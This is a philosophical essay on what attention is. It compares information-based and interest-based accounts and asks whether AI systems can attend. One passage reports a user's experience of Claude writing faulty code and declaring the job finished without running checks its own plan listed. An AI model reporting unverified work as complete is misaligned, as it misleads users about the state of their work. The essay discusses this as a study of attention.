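# What attention is, and whether artificial systems can have it

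## The question and the background it needs

Attention is the selectivity of mental life. At any moment a person could see, hear, remember or do far more than she can deal with, and attention gives a few of these things priority over the rest. Philosophers have written about attention since at least Descartes, and psychologists were running experiments on it by the late nineteenth century, but they still disagree about what it is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* (2017) opens with this disagreement. Some think attention is a way of managing information, while others think it is a way of managing interests, or ranking what matters to the one who attends. People usually do both together, so the difference is easy to overlook. AI systems handle a great deal of information but may have no interests at all, so they may manage information without managing interests.

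### One case, two descriptions

A mother at a noisy party is following a friend's story when her child cries in the next room. For the next few seconds, she cannot report what her friend is saying.

One way to describe this is that she has selected one signal from many. Her ears deliver more sound than she can follow, including a dozen voices, music, glasses and the cry. Until now the friend's voice was reaching whatever works out the meaning of words, and now the cry reaches it instead. Explaining this would mean finding the point at which the selection happens and the features of the cry that caused it to be selected.

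The other description starts from what she cares about. Her friend, good manners and the end of the story all matter to her, in some order of priority. The cry has changed that order, and as a result she now hears the cry clearly and the story hardly at all.

Both descriptions could be true of her, since both sides can accept that she loves her child and that her brain picked out the sound. They disagree about which of these facts is her attention. On the first description, her love explains why her brain selected this sound, and a creature with the same switching but no love would attend just as she does. On the second, that creature would not be attending.

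Experiments do not decide between the two descriptions, and they support the case itself less firmly than one might expect. In *Longitudinal changes in attention bias to infant crying in primiparous mothers*, Hiraoka, Makita and colleagues (2023) asked first-time mothers to name the colour of printed text while ignoring a two-second sound played just before it. The sound was their own baby's cry, an unfamiliar baby's cry, or white noise matched to the loudness pattern of either cry. Mothers took about two thirds of a second to answer, and were about 6 milliseconds slower after the sounds from their own baby. That figure combines the cry with the noise matched to it, so the loudness pattern may explain part of the delay. At two months, the mothers who slowed down more also reported a stronger wish to pick up a crying baby, which fits the second description. But the correlation was modest (0.37),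 was one of about two dozen, and had disappeared six months later.

The better-known finding, that people sometimes catch their own name in talk they are ignoring, also has problems. *Neurophysiological Evidence for Semantic Processing of Irrelevant Speech* describes the earlier experiments as extremely artificial and their results as conflicting. The party example therefore illustrates two ways of thinking about attention but isn't evidence for either.

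### What an account of attention has to cover

The first feature of attention is selectivity, and theorists disagree even about its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* sorts them into three groups. Some trace selectivity to a limit on how much the brain can process at once. Others trace it to a limit on how many trains of thought a thinker can consciously entertain. A third group appeals to neither kind of limit and argues that a person has to select because some actions are incompatible. However fast her brain works, she cannot both run to the nursery and stay nodding at her friend.

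Then there is the difference between attention that a person gives and attention that something takes from her. The cry took the mother's. For the other kind, William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), still the usual starting point for the subject, imagined a dinner guest who resolutely listens to a neighbour's dull advice, murmured in a low voice, while everybody else is laughing over something exciting. James thought that nobody can keep this up for more than a few seconds at a stretch. What passes for sustained effort is a series of returns. Whether the effort is a real force or only the feeling that goes with a collision of other forces, he thought psychology could not say. (He leaned towards a real force, for ethical reasons.)

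An account of attention must also cover more than the senses. A mathematician absorbed in a proof is attending, and so is a juggler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists in the late nineteenth century built rival theories around different central cases. E. B. Titchener chose perception, Alexander Bain action, and G. F. Stout reflective thought. Some researchers now doubt that one theory could cover everything. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), a reply to the charge that the study of visual attention is in crisis, defends "attention" as a loose and useful word and warns that settling on a single definition can mislead the field. If that is right, "can a machine attend?" may have several answers, one for each thing the word refers to.

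Finally, attention comes in degrees, so an account that gives only a yes or a no is incomplete. James described a range from concentration on a single object to a blank, scattered state in which a person stares at nothing and cannot start getting dressed. People can also split their attention, up to a point. James reports that the French psychologist Paulhan wrote out four lines of Racine while reciting eleven of Musset. Doing both at once took him 40 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for doing one after the other.

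### The subject and its parts

The mother attends to the cry. Her auditory cortex responds to it but does not attend to it, just as the cortex was not following the story before. Philosophers call facts about the whole person "personal-level" and facts about her components "sub-personal". The two are easy to confuse because the components change when the person attends. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, activity in the relay stations between the eye and the visual cortex varied with what people were attending to. This is good evidence about how early in visual processing attention has an effect, but it does not show that the relay stations themselves attend.

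The confusion is even easier to make with machines, because engineers already use the word "attention" for one of their parts. In a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, "attention" is a weighted averaging of the representations of pieces of text. Using that name doesn't settle whether the model attends to anything, or whether a larger system built around it does.

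In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list attention among ten faculties to test in AI systems. They define it as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular aspects of what a system perceives, thinks about or has to do, and they judge it by what the system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. They recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and instructions, but acknowledge that the same model will then seem more intelligent when it is better equipped. Their definition doesn't require interests, so a system that focuses its resources well enough meets it even if nothing matters to that system.

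An information account of attention can be about the whole person as well as the brain. On this version, a person's attending consists in her selecting information, whatever moved her to select it. Applying the information account to the brain and the interest account to the person therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two accounts can still conflict about the person.

### Two accounts and their ancestors

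An *information account* is any view on which attention is essentially the selection, routing or weighting of information. The classic text is James's definition, in which the mind takes possession, "in clear and vivid form", of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, and withdraws from some things to deal effectively with others. Without the vividness, attention on this definition is picking one item from several in order to handle it well. The psychologist Donald Broadbent recast that idea in 1958 in terms of communication channels with limited capacity. On an information account, interests can still influence what is selected, but they are not part of what selection is.

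An *interests account* is any view on which attention is essentially the ranking of things by the interests or needs of the one who attends. A passage in James, a page before his definition, supports this view too. He writes that millions of things are present to his senses but never enter his experience, because they have no interest for him. His example is dogs bred for generations among the statues of the Vatican, which would never become connoisseurs of sculpture but would know the smells at the foot of the pedestals better than any human keeper could. The English philosopher F. H. Bradley had gone further in 1886, counting any function of body or mind as active attention if an interest prompts it and it leaves us engrossed in what it produces. The contemporary philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings takes attention to be, roughly, the mental prioritising of some things over others based on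 our collected interests, according to the notes to Brain Inspired's *Attention and the Self* (2022), a podcast interview with her. Johnson's *(at)tending to your needs* explains the function of attention by a subject's needs, whereas rival accounts appeal to tasks.

James's view does not fit neatly into either camp. He thought that interest causes attention, but that attention itself consists of two processes, neither of which is an interest: adjusting the sense organs, and "preperception", which is forming an image of the thing in advance so that the mind is ready for it. On this account, the mother in the first half of the party case can follow her friend through the noise because the friend's earlier words have already partly brought each new word to mind by the time she hears it. He also held that people make an effort to attend only for the sake of some further interest, whereas a loud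 or sudden enough noise will catch attention whatever it is. If he is right, a creature without interests could have at most involuntary attention.

### A process or a manner

James and Bradley also disagreed about what kind of thing attention is. James looked for the processes that make it up. In 1886 Bradley denied that there were any, arguing that no one kind of act is the act of attention, though he later changed his mind. John Locke took a similar view two centuries earlier when he classed attention as a mode of thinking. Limping is a mode of walking in the same sense, because someone who has explained walking doesn't need a separate theory of some further process that occurs in limping.

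Burnett (2025), in *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem*, describes a test from the philosopher Christopher Mole for telling the two kinds of thing apart. The test is whether we have to know what X is before we can say what it is to do something in an X-ing manner, or the other way round. With oxidation, we have to start with the chemical reaction, because nobody can say what it is for something to happen in the manner of an oxidation without knowing that reaction. With teaching, we have to start with the manner. A hen busy with her chicks and a professor advising a dissertation can both be teaching, and no list of the movements involved will show what makes them teaching.

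Burnett illustrates this with a story from Philipp Koralus. Martians arrive on Earth and start learning English. They master "rust" quickly, because they can identify it with a chemical assay. They can't work out "employment", because it seems to cover telling jokes, blowing up buildings and writing books, but only on some occasions. However closely they study the movements, they also need to know the arrangement under which people perform them.

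Mole compares attention to employment. He thinks a person attends when the mental resources relevant to her task work together on it, whichever resources those are. Burnett takes this to mean that attention is all-or-nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Mole accepts partial attention and considers full attention rare. This reading fits better with the fact that attention comes in degrees.

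Whether attention is a process or a manner of doing something affects how an investigator would look for it in a machine. If it is a process, the investigator can examine the system's internal workings for it or a close enough counterpart. If it is a manner, no component will settle the question, and the investigator has to ask how the system does whatever it is doing, and in what circumstances. This choice is independent of the one between information and interests. Bradley combined interests with manner, but ranking one's interests could also be a process, and a system might handle information in a more or less attentive manner.

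### The puzzle

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a task. Suppose one reads a clinic's overnight messages, passes over the two hundred appointment requests, and moves a message from a man with chest pain to the top. It has picked one signal out of many and acted on it, much as the mother did. If the agent wants nothing, and nothing goes better or worse for it whichever message it picks, is it attending to the man's message? Saying yes is easy on an information account of attention but hard on an interests account.

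People have begun to ask whether existing AI systems have attention. *LLMs lack latent attention?* (Hicks, 2026) applies an account by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Hicks had just heard Bruineberg present the account, which Hicks calls interest-based, and had spent three weeks writing software with Claude. As Hicks describes it, part of the account is that people keep track of many interests they aren't currently acting on, so that a small change in circumstances can activate the relevant one. Claude was excellent at finding bugs when Hicks asked it to. When Hicks didn't ask, it would write faulty code and declare the job finished, even when its own plan ended with a list of checks. Hicks concludes that Claude seems to lack this background monitoring.

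That is one user's experience over a few weeks, and newer models may behave differently. The more lasting difficulty is that the lapse, like the party example, can be described in two ways. Perhaps Claude gave the checks too little weight among everything else in its input, or perhaps it had no standing concern for working code that an untested file could activate. Hicks credits Claude with the goal of producing reliable software, at least in a session where a user has asked for some. Anyone who denies that a goal typed in by a user is an interest of Claude's will think Claude had no such concern to activate.

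The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists think nothing can attend to a thing without being conscious of it. On their view, an unconscious agent cannot attend to anything, whatever the argument about interests shows. That argument therefore needs separate treatment.

Much then depends on what "information" and "interest" mean. "Information" can be a measure, in bits, of how much a signal reduces uncertainty, regardless of what the signal is about. A spam filter has plenty of information in this sense, so if selecting it were enough for attention, a spam filter would have attention. "Information" can also mean information about something, which can be true or false, or can serve as a guide. It is less obvious that the clinic's agent has any of this kind for itself. "Interest" can mean taking an interest in something or having a stake in it. A gambler takes an interest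 in the roulette wheel but has a stake in staying away from it. The agent might take an interest in chest pain, in the thin sense of being disposed to seek out reports of it and respond, but only the patient has a stake in the matter. And if a signal can inform a system only when the system has some end for the signal to serve, an agent with information but no interests may be impossible.

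## Attention as the management of information

Donald Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) gave psychologists a way to study attention without asking what people care about. The behaviourists who dominated psychology before him had mostly neglected the subject because no outward behaviour reliably goes with attending. Someone with knitted brows may be concentrating, pretending to concentrate, or frowning out of habit. Broadbent borrowed his ideas from telephone engineering. An exchange receives calls on many lines but can pass on only a limited number, and an engineer can calculate how much traffic it can handle without knowing what the callers are saying. Broadbent thought the brain faced a similar problem. He correctly predicted that psychologists would keep communication theory's emphasis on limits of capacity even if the theory itself went out of fashion.

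Broadbent's model has two systems. The first has a large capacity and automatically processes everything that reaches the senses. It feeds a second system, which does more with what it receives but has much less capacity, so most of what the first system processes never reaches it. The junction between the two is the bottleneck. Psychologists who followed Broadbent held that a person attends to a thing when her representation of it passes through this bottleneck.

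Broadbent was more cautious. The word "attention" is rare in his book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and he mostly used it for shifts of attention, meaning the work of whatever controls the bottleneck. He showed where such controls would be needed but did not claim to have a theory of them. Later debates were about where the bottleneck is and hardly addressed what determines which information gets through.

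Even so, the approach has advantages. An experimenter can measure how much of an ignored message a person takes in, or how much a second task slows her down, much more easily than how much she cares. The approach also explains the effects of a slammed door and of a deliberate effort to listen with one theory, because both act on the same selection mechanism. It does not require a meaningless bang to serve any interest of the listener, and it can still include love and fear among the causes of selection.

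### Where the bottleneck is

Broadbent put the bottleneck early, so that selection happens before the brain works out what a sound means. On his view, the large system detects only simple physical features such as pitch, loudness and direction. A person should therefore always be able to tell that people are talking next door, but should have to listen to find out what they are talking about.

Dichotic listening experiments fitted this view well. In these experiments, each ear gets a different message through headphones and the listener has to follow one of them. Colin Cherry found in 1953 that people took in very little of the other. Broadbent played different items to the two ears at the same moment and asked people to repeat them in any order. They gave everything from one ear and then everything from the other. When he asked for the items in the order they had arrived, which meant switching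 between ears, accuracy dropped sharply.

The difficulty was that if the brain doesn't register what an ignored sound means, the meaning can't draw attention to it. A mother could notice a shrill cry, but her daughter's name would not stand out for its meaning. The reports of people catching their own names suggest that meaning can draw attention, though those experiments are shaky. Better evidence comes from negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to an item when they have just ignored something related to it. Tipper and Driver showed in 1988 that the two can be related in meaning. Participants in such experiments typically can't say what the ignored items meant, so their brains must have processed some of the meaning without their knowing. Anne Treisman, Broadbent's student, had already suggested replacing his filter with something more like a volume control, which turns ignored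 messages down without shutting them off.

The rival theory, late selection, which J. A. Deutsch and Diana Deutsch proposed in 1963, placed the bottleneck after perception. According to this theory, the brain automatically detects all or nearly all perceivable properties, including meaning. Selection determines only what the person becomes conscious of and what enters working memory, the short-term store used in thinking. The theory predicts negative priming, but it also implies that attention makes no difference to the early stages of perception, which is false. In 2002, O'Connor and colleagues reported that attention affects visual signals in the lateral geniculate nuclei, the relay stations between the eye and the visual cortex, before those signals reach the cortex.

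According to Nilli Lavie's load theory, from the mid-1990s, the position of the bottleneck depends on the task. Perceptual capacity is limited, but the brain uses all of it, first on the task and then on everything else. Finding a square among many different shapes uses up that capacity, so the brain barely processes a distractor at the edge of the screen, whereas finding a square among circles leaves enough capacity to process the distractor too. The theory therefore predicts that people will be less distractible when a task is visually harder, which most people wouldn't guess. Behavioural and brain-imaging experiments have supported this prediction.

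Load theory has problems too. Yehoshua Tsal, who wrote the original paper with Lavie, argued in 2013 with Hanna Benoni that psychologists had never defined "load" precisely, so they risked calling a task high-load because distractors failed to interfere and then explaining the failure by the load. There is also evidence that familiar distractors get through under high load when unfamiliar ones don't. If only the remaining capacity mattered, the two kinds should fare alike, so the person's history with a distractor also makes a difference.

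By then most psychologists had given up looking for a single bottleneck in one place. Some now think there are several bottlenecks, and others think capacity is limited throughout the brain without any bottlenecks.

### Reading while taking dictation

Some psychologists doubted that capacity was the problem at all. In the 1970s Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two students practise reading short stories while writing down dictated words, for five hours a week. At first the students read slowly and their handwriting suffered. After about six weeks they read as fast and understood as much as when they were only reading.

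But the students were not yet taking in much of the dictation. They could remember only 35 of the several thousand words they had written, and they failed to notice when twenty in a row came from a single category. The experimenters then asked them to write down the category each word belonged to instead of the word itself, and with further practice they could do this while still reading at normal speed. That is hard to do without registering what the words mean, and in Broadbent's model the small system handles meaning.

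In 1980, Hirst and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the students had merely learned to switch very quickly, using the predictable stretches of a story to catch the next word. When they moved trained readers from stories to encyclopaedia articles, which are less predictable and offer fewer such gaps, the skill carried over. The writing did not seem to have become automatic either, because other participants learned to copy whole sentences while reading and understood what they copied.

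Two students is a very small sample, and the results don't show that capacity is unlimited. Practice may reduce the capacity each task needs until both fit within an unchanged limit. The experiments do count against a fixed limit that allows only one demanding task at a time. Neisser concluded that where a bottleneck exists, it often lies in coordinating behaviour, since nobody can look in two directions at once or throw a ball and write with the same hand. Later theorists extended this into the idea that selection serves action, an alternative to both accounts.

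Opinion has shifted on whether attention depends on limited processing capacity. The neurologist Marsel Mesulam wrote in 1983 that a brain with infinite processing capacity would have little need for attention. Bruineberg (2023) notes in *Adversarial inference* that this sentence is missing from the revised edition of 2000. The shift is not a serious setback for the information account, because a system can have reasons to favour some information over the rest even when it has room for all of it. Two of the best-developed theories of attention explain attention this way.

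### Selection by competition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates selection from scarcity by noting that a well-run contest produces a winner however many competitors there are and however good they are. The contest can be a simple race, in which each candidate runs its own process and the best result wins, or a struggle, in which the candidates also suppress one another. Neither kind of contest requires the system to be short of capacity.

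Robert Desimone, John Duncan and John Reynolds developed the theory of biased competition, which explains attention mainly through competition between objects. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to one patch of the visual field, and when two objects fall in that patch, they compete to influence its response. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second for a red bar alone and 10 times a second for a green bar alone. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of recordings from monkeys.) With both bars present, it might fire 25 times a second. If the animal attends to the red bar, the rate rises towards 40, and if it attends to the green bar, the rate falls towards 10, as though the ignored bar had partly vanished.

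A bright or novel object has an advantage from the start of the competition. A "top-down" signal from elsewhere in the brain can also favour one object without fixing the result. This signal comes largely from prefrontal areas involved in holding in mind what the animal is looking for. Some theorists identify attention with the biasing signal, and others with the whole competition, including every process that can influence it.

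The theory explains in detail how one representation wins out over another. But it doesn't explain why the bias favours one thing rather than another, a gap Broadbent had also left. A woman looking for her cup in the kitchen is biased towards cup-shaped things because she wants coffee, but the model starts with the image of the cup already in place.

### Weighting signals by their reliability

The other theory of this kind does try to explain where the bias comes from, and in terms of information alone. Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) introduce it in *Attention in the predictive mind* by comparing the brain to someone who runs a network of informants. She could ask them to report what they know, or she could tell them what she believes and have them report only her mistakes, which saves a lot of messages if she is usually right. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark think the brain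 uses the second method throughout. On their view, each level of processing sends predictions to the level below and gets back only the errors in them.

Corrections from more reliable signals should count for more. The measure of reliability here is *precision*, the inverse of a signal's variance. A precise signal fluctuates little when the thing it measures stays the same. It may still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

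For two signals with independent errors that follow a bell curve, the standard rule for revising an estimate is:

new estimate = old estimate + (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂) / (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the prediction errors, that is, how far each signal lies from the old estimate. The two signals have precisions p₁ and p₂, and the old estimate has precision p₀.

For example, suppose a woman is watching a ventriloquist who is at 10 degrees, with the dummy straight ahead of her at 0 degrees. Her old estimate of where the voice comes from is 5 degrees, but it is so vague that p₀ is practically zero. Vision, which shows the dummy's mouth moving, puts the voice at 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so its variance and precision are both 1. Hearing puts the voice at 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, so its precision is 1/9. The errors are −5 and +5. The rule gives a correction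 of (−5 + 5/9) ÷ (10/9), or −4, so the new estimate is 1 degree and she hears the voice as coming from the dummy.

Suppose stage smoke fills the theatre, raising the standard deviation for vision to 9 degrees and lowering its precision to 1/81. The errors are still −5 and +5, but the correction is now +4 and the estimate is 9 degrees. The voice now seems to come from nearer the ventriloquist because vision has less weight.

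On this theory, attention is the adjustment of those weights. Clark (2013), in *The many faces of precision*, describes it as turning up the gain on selected groups of error-signaling units. The brain selects because some signals are noisier than others, not because of a bottleneck, and which ones are noisy changes with the situation.

Involuntary attention fits this account well. Strong noise is rarer than weak noise, so a strong signal is usually fairly clean, and a brain that has learned this will give a loud bang heavy weight by default. Pointing fingers and arrows have often preceded a clear view of something, so the brain can also learn to expect precise signals from where they point.

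### The choice between two films

Voluntary attention is harder to explain. In 1975 Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to show people two films in the same place at once, one of a hand-clapping game and one of a ball game. People found it easy to follow one game and ignore the other, and they could switch as soon as they chose to, but they were bad at following both at once.

A prediction-based theory explains some of this well. In this theory, the brain applies the hypothesis "hand game" to the whole jumble and picks out the parts that the hypothesis predicts, so it doesn't have to separate the films before making sense of them. Following both games is hard because two games almost never take place in the same spot, and it is difficult to predict such a scene in detail.

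The theory needs the concept of precision because the size of the prediction errors can't explain which game a viewer attends to. While she follows the hand game, she is predicting hands, so most of the errors come from the ball game. If attention went to the biggest errors, it would keep leaving whatever she was watching. If it went to the smallest, it would move away from anything surprising.

Ransom and colleagues argue that precision doesn't explain this case either. Neither film is clearer than the other, and nothing in the viewer's experience suggests that one of them will be. Yet she can shift her attention from the hands to the ball on a whim. If her brain sets the weights by tracking how reliable signals are, it has no basis for changing them at that moment.

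Hohwy answers that some expectations make themselves true. When the viewer's brain expects precise signals from the ball game, it can turn up the gain on them, which makes them stand out better against the background noise and so become more precise. Ransom and colleagues accept this but point out that it is equally true of the hand game, so the expectation can't be the reason she picked one film over the other.

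They trace the problem to the theory's allowing only one kind of content, namely claims about how things are, or would be, to which the brain can assign a probability. Instructions such as "watch the ball game" and questions such as "who has the ball?" are neither true nor false, so a system that only updates probabilities has no place for them. They also reject in advance a rule such as "attend to what you decide to attend to", since deciding to attend is what needs explaining.

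Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replies that these critics trace voluntary attention to desires, which they leave unanalysed, when they should trace it to changing sets of beliefs. In the case of the films, the belief might be that one is now going to follow the ball. Clark's later defence, *Beyond desire*, extends the idea to motivation in general. On this view, desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape what the brain predicts, and a person acts to make those predictions come true.

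The reply keeps the theory uniform, but it stretches the word "belief", which Clark himself puts in quotation marks. Ordinarily, when a belief doesn't match the world, we have reason to change the belief. The belief that one is going to follow the ball isn't a response to evidence about the films, and when it doesn't match what one is doing, one changes what one is doing, as with a desire or an intention. So even if Clark is right that the brain represents everything in one format, some of those representations function as desires, and the theory of attention needs them.

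The difficulty extends beyond deliberate choice. In *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020), Ransom and other colleagues point out that things people associate with reward or punishment can capture attention even when the person expects the signal to be imprecise. A baby's cry, muffled by a wall and half lost in music, is an unreliable signal, so a theory that weights signals only by reliability should give it a low weight. One solution, proposed in *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, is to let feeling help set the estimates of precision. The weights then depend partly on what matters to the perceiver, not only on how noisy her signals are.

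### Goals in the definitions

Psychologists outside this debate also refer to goals when they define attention. Buschman and Kastner, in a 2015 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define it as giving priority to the neural representations "most relevant to one's current behavioral goals", which they say is necessary because the brain has limited capacity. Reynolds and Desimone wrote in 2000 that the visual system copes with its limits by directing a limited channel to "locations or objects of interest". Accounts based on precision can also refer to goals. In *Attention and distraction in the predictive brain*, Slagter and van Moorselaar (2021) attribute distraction by irrelevant things to the brain's need to predict which signals will provide precise information for goal-directed behaviour.

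Limited capacity explains why a system must leave something out, but not what it leaves out. A telephone exchange that connected callers at random would still stay within its capacity. These definitions include goals and interests to explain what the system selects, which raises the question of whether attention can be purely a matter of information.

A defender of the information account can reply that the definitions confuse what attention is with what it is for. The heart's function is to circulate blood, but a heart that pumps badly is still a heart. Similarly, selection could be useful because it usually serves a person's goals, and still be attention when it doesn't. There is good reason to accept this reply. Read literally, Buschman and Kastner's wording implies that someone who can't stop listening to a quarrel at the next table while her own work waits isn't attending to the quarrel,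 because it's irrelevant to her current goals. But she plainly is attending to it, so attention can't require relevance to current goals.

That doesn't settle the question for interests, which are broader than current goals. She may well be interested in other people's quarrels. And in a model of the visual cortex, "objects of interest" may mean only "whatever the biasing signal favours", in which case a camera that follows moving shapes has objects of interest too.

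### Information and distraction

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon extended the idea of limited capacity from the laboratory to large organisations, whose managers receive more reports than they can read. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to the way lettuce runs short as rabbits multiply, using the example of a pair that his neighbours bought for their daughter at Easter (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon thought of people as serial devices, like the computers of his day, able to attend to only one thing at a time. He advised organisations on how to design the flow of information so that it doesn't pile up.

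Later writers turned this into an explanation of why people can't put down their phones. James Williams compares the problem to Tetris, where the player copes easily until the blocks fall too fast. If he is right, the remedy is to put up barriers against information.

Bruineberg, the philosopher whose account Hicks applied to Claude, thinks this view gets distraction wrong. If too much information were the cause, people should have found attention easy to control when they had less information. Christian monks in the early Middle Ages had very little by modern standards, yet they had to work hard to keep their minds on what they were doing. Much distraction also starts without any incoming information. A person waiting for a train, with notifications off and nothing on the screen, feels an urge to check her email. She is looking for more information rather than failing to keep it out. Bruineberg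 quotes a heavy smartphone user who, when bored, kept going back to the same article in a news app, hoping for a new story. An app that blocks advertisements wouldn't help that person, but one that stops the user from opening the news might.

This is a strong objection to Simon's picture as an account of distraction, but a weaker one to his advice for managers, who do have too many reports. It also doesn't refute every information account. Bruineberg's explanation uses a model from the same family as the precision theory, in which an agent scores each possible course of action on how close it will bring the agent to observations it desires and how much uncertainty it will remove. In this model, people check their inboxes because something new may have arrived since the last look, so checking always scores well on removing uncertainty, and it takes almost no effort.

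He presents the model as a tool for thinking, since the existing simulations handle only simple tasks. The two counts are separate, so the second still operates in an agent without interests, one that desires no observation more than any other. Actions likely to give such an agent clear information will still stand out for it. The model can therefore produce a kind of curiosity without desires, but it needs desires to explain why someone waiting for news from a hospital keeps checking her messages and not the weather forecast, when she is equally uncertain about both.

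## Attention as the management of interests

A person waiting for news from a hospital checks her messages and ignores the weather forecast because she cares about the news and not the weather. Interests accounts of attention are based on this ordinary explanation. On these accounts, attending is ordering things by what she cares about, and her brain carries out this ordering by routing signals.

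Part of the case for this view is that Broadbent's model and biased competition both explain how one thing gets selected over others, but not why that thing does. Carolyn Dicey Jennings makes the same complaint about predictive theories of the brain in her 2022 interview with Brain Inspired. She thinks they leave out motivation, which she considers central, though she doesn't think they are wrong.

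### Bradley's two conditions

F. H. Bradley gave an early and blunt version of this view in 1886. He defined active attention as any kind of activity that is prompted by an interest and leaves us engrossed in its product.

A pupil that narrows in bright light fails the first condition because no interest prompts it. A woman who scratches an itch while reading a novel meets the first condition but fails the second, because the novel, not the itch, engrosses her. The definition explains why the same behaviour can be attention in one case and not in another. A customs officer and a man waiting for a bus may stare at the same van, but only the officer is attending to it.

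If any function can be attention, then what the instances have in common must be something other than their function, and an interest is a plausible candidate. But the definition doesn't explain what an interest is. It also covers only the case of a single interest, whereas most people have several conflicting interests at most moments. The mother at the party is interested in both her friend's story and her child. Jennings's theory is about what resolves such conflicts.

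### Ranking by the whole set

Jennings (2020), in *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, starts with selection, which she defines as giving some objects, processes or events priority over others. Filters select in this sense. A coffee filter separates liquid from grounds by their qualities, and a gumball machine separates one gumball from the rest for no reason. A neuron that fires only when light falls on one spot is a filter for that spot. Like most researchers, Jennings doesn't count this as attention, because what a single neuron selects need not move the organism. Adding more filters doesn't produce attention either, because a series of coffee filters still only filters.

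Jennings points out that many scientific papers on attention open with almost the same sentence, saying that the visual system receives more at any moment than it can process. That is a reason to expect some kind of selection, but it doesn't distinguish attention from filtering. Some authors add that the system selects what is relevant to behaviour, which at least places the selection at the level of the whole organism, but even this may not be enough. Jennings credits the philosopher Sebastian Watzl with the example of a worm that uses hydrogen peroxide to detect and avoid light. The whole worm responds, but it could plausibly do so without attention.

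Jennings's own answer in the interview brings in a subject. She describes an interest as a tendency to seek something out and respond to it in a certain way, and a self as a collection of such interests. Any group of things can be called a collection, but Jennings accepts the common philosophical view that whatever exists should have some power to cause things. The collection must therefore do something, and she thinks it ranks its members. A listener with a podcast playing and a hot cup of tea in front of her has an interest in each. Her attention puts one above the other, and may reverse them a minute later. By ranking its members, the collection constrains them, letting some become dominant, and through them it acts on the world.

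Prioritising has to involve the listener's whole set of interests. If her thirst and curiosity simply competed and the stronger one won, she would attend to either the tea or the podcast, but nobody would have prioritised anything. It would be the same sort of contest as when two coloured bars compete to drive a neuron in the visual cortex. If the ranking depends on the whole set, her other interests can change the result. She may leave the tea alone because she wants to sleep well tonight, even though she isn't sleepy now.

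Jennings turns this into a fairly undemanding test, on which selection involves attention if and only if feedback from the subject makes some difference to it. She looks for this feedback in signals from the prefrontal cortex. Cells in the fovea, at the centre of the retina, respond more to certain wavelengths of light regardless of what the subject cares about, so their selection fails the test.

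In *The death and rebirth of attention*, Jennings traces a person's first interests to evolution and early upbringing. When these interests conflict, the person can make an effort and tip the balance towards one of them. Jennings takes this to be the basis of free agency, which is a much bigger claim than a theory of attention needs. If an inherited predisposition has lost to a person's other interests every time they conflicted, Jennings regards it as cast out, no longer belonging to her as a subject, though it still isn't external in the way a noise is.

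Involuntary capture looks like a counterexample, since a slammed door gets a person's attention whether or not they want to give it. Jennings replies that striking stimuli and interests are inputs to one system, which weighs them against each other. She accepts that if a stimulus took over purely passively, this wouldn't be attention. Her theory therefore predicts that what people care about should affect whether something captures their attention.

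The theory also gives a reason why attention is limited. Jennings thinks attention gets its power from brain activity that is large-scale in space and time, and that two such processes at once would have to split that power. On this view, the limit varies with the person and the circumstances. A varying limit fits better than a fixed one with the students who learned to read while taking dictation.

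### What attention is for

Jennings treats interests as tendencies, and some tendencies are bad for the people who have them. An addict strongly tends to seek out a drug, so the drug may well rank high among her interests. Johnson wants a theory that can explain what is wrong with attention like hers, and so starts from needs instead.

On Johnson's account, the function of attention is to channel a creature's cognitive resources in ways that serve its needs. These resources include whatever abilities to perceive, reason and use concepts the creature has at the time. A basketball player attending to the ball follows it from player to player, prepares to dribble and works out where to stand to block a shot. Her attention consists in managing all these activities. The account covers only creatures with some flexibility in how they respond, because attention has no role if the stimulus and the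 creature's wiring fix its response.

Johnson's companion paper, *Attending Well in the Attention Economy*, explains "function" by what philosophers call *selected effects*. A trait's function is the effect that earlier instances of the trait had and that explains why the trait is still around. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The noise helps doctors, but only the pumping explains why vertebrates still have hearts, so pumping is the function. A heart that can't pump still has that function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. (The selection need not be biological. Culture and learning by reinforcement can also do the selecting.)

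One difficulty is that a person's attention is rarely arranged in exactly the same way twice, so nothing can have selected the particular arrangement. Johnson answers that a chameleon can match a pattern no chameleon has ever stood on, because evolution selected a mechanism for matching whatever is underneath, not a skin for each pattern. In the same way, attention's function is to fit the mind's priorities to the person's current needs, whatever they are.

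Attention can fail in two ways, much as a chameleon's camouflage can. A person may be unable to organise her thoughts around any goal, like a chameleon whose skin doesn't match the surface it is on. Or she may direct her mind efficiently towards the wrong goal, as an addict does in getting the drug. This is like a chameleon matching a surface so conspicuous that predators see the animal anyway.

Johnson gives needs four marks:

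- They are substantive. Making potato-leek soup requires leeks, but a person can drop the plan and lose nothing important.
- They are subjective, in that they depend partly on a person's projects and her idea of herself. An aspiring philosopher needs time to write, and someone with another career may not.
- They don't reduce to biological requirements. People need political representation and creative expression even where their survival isn't at stake.
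- They are external to motivation. Someone with depression can recognise that she needs to look after herself and still find no reason to do it.

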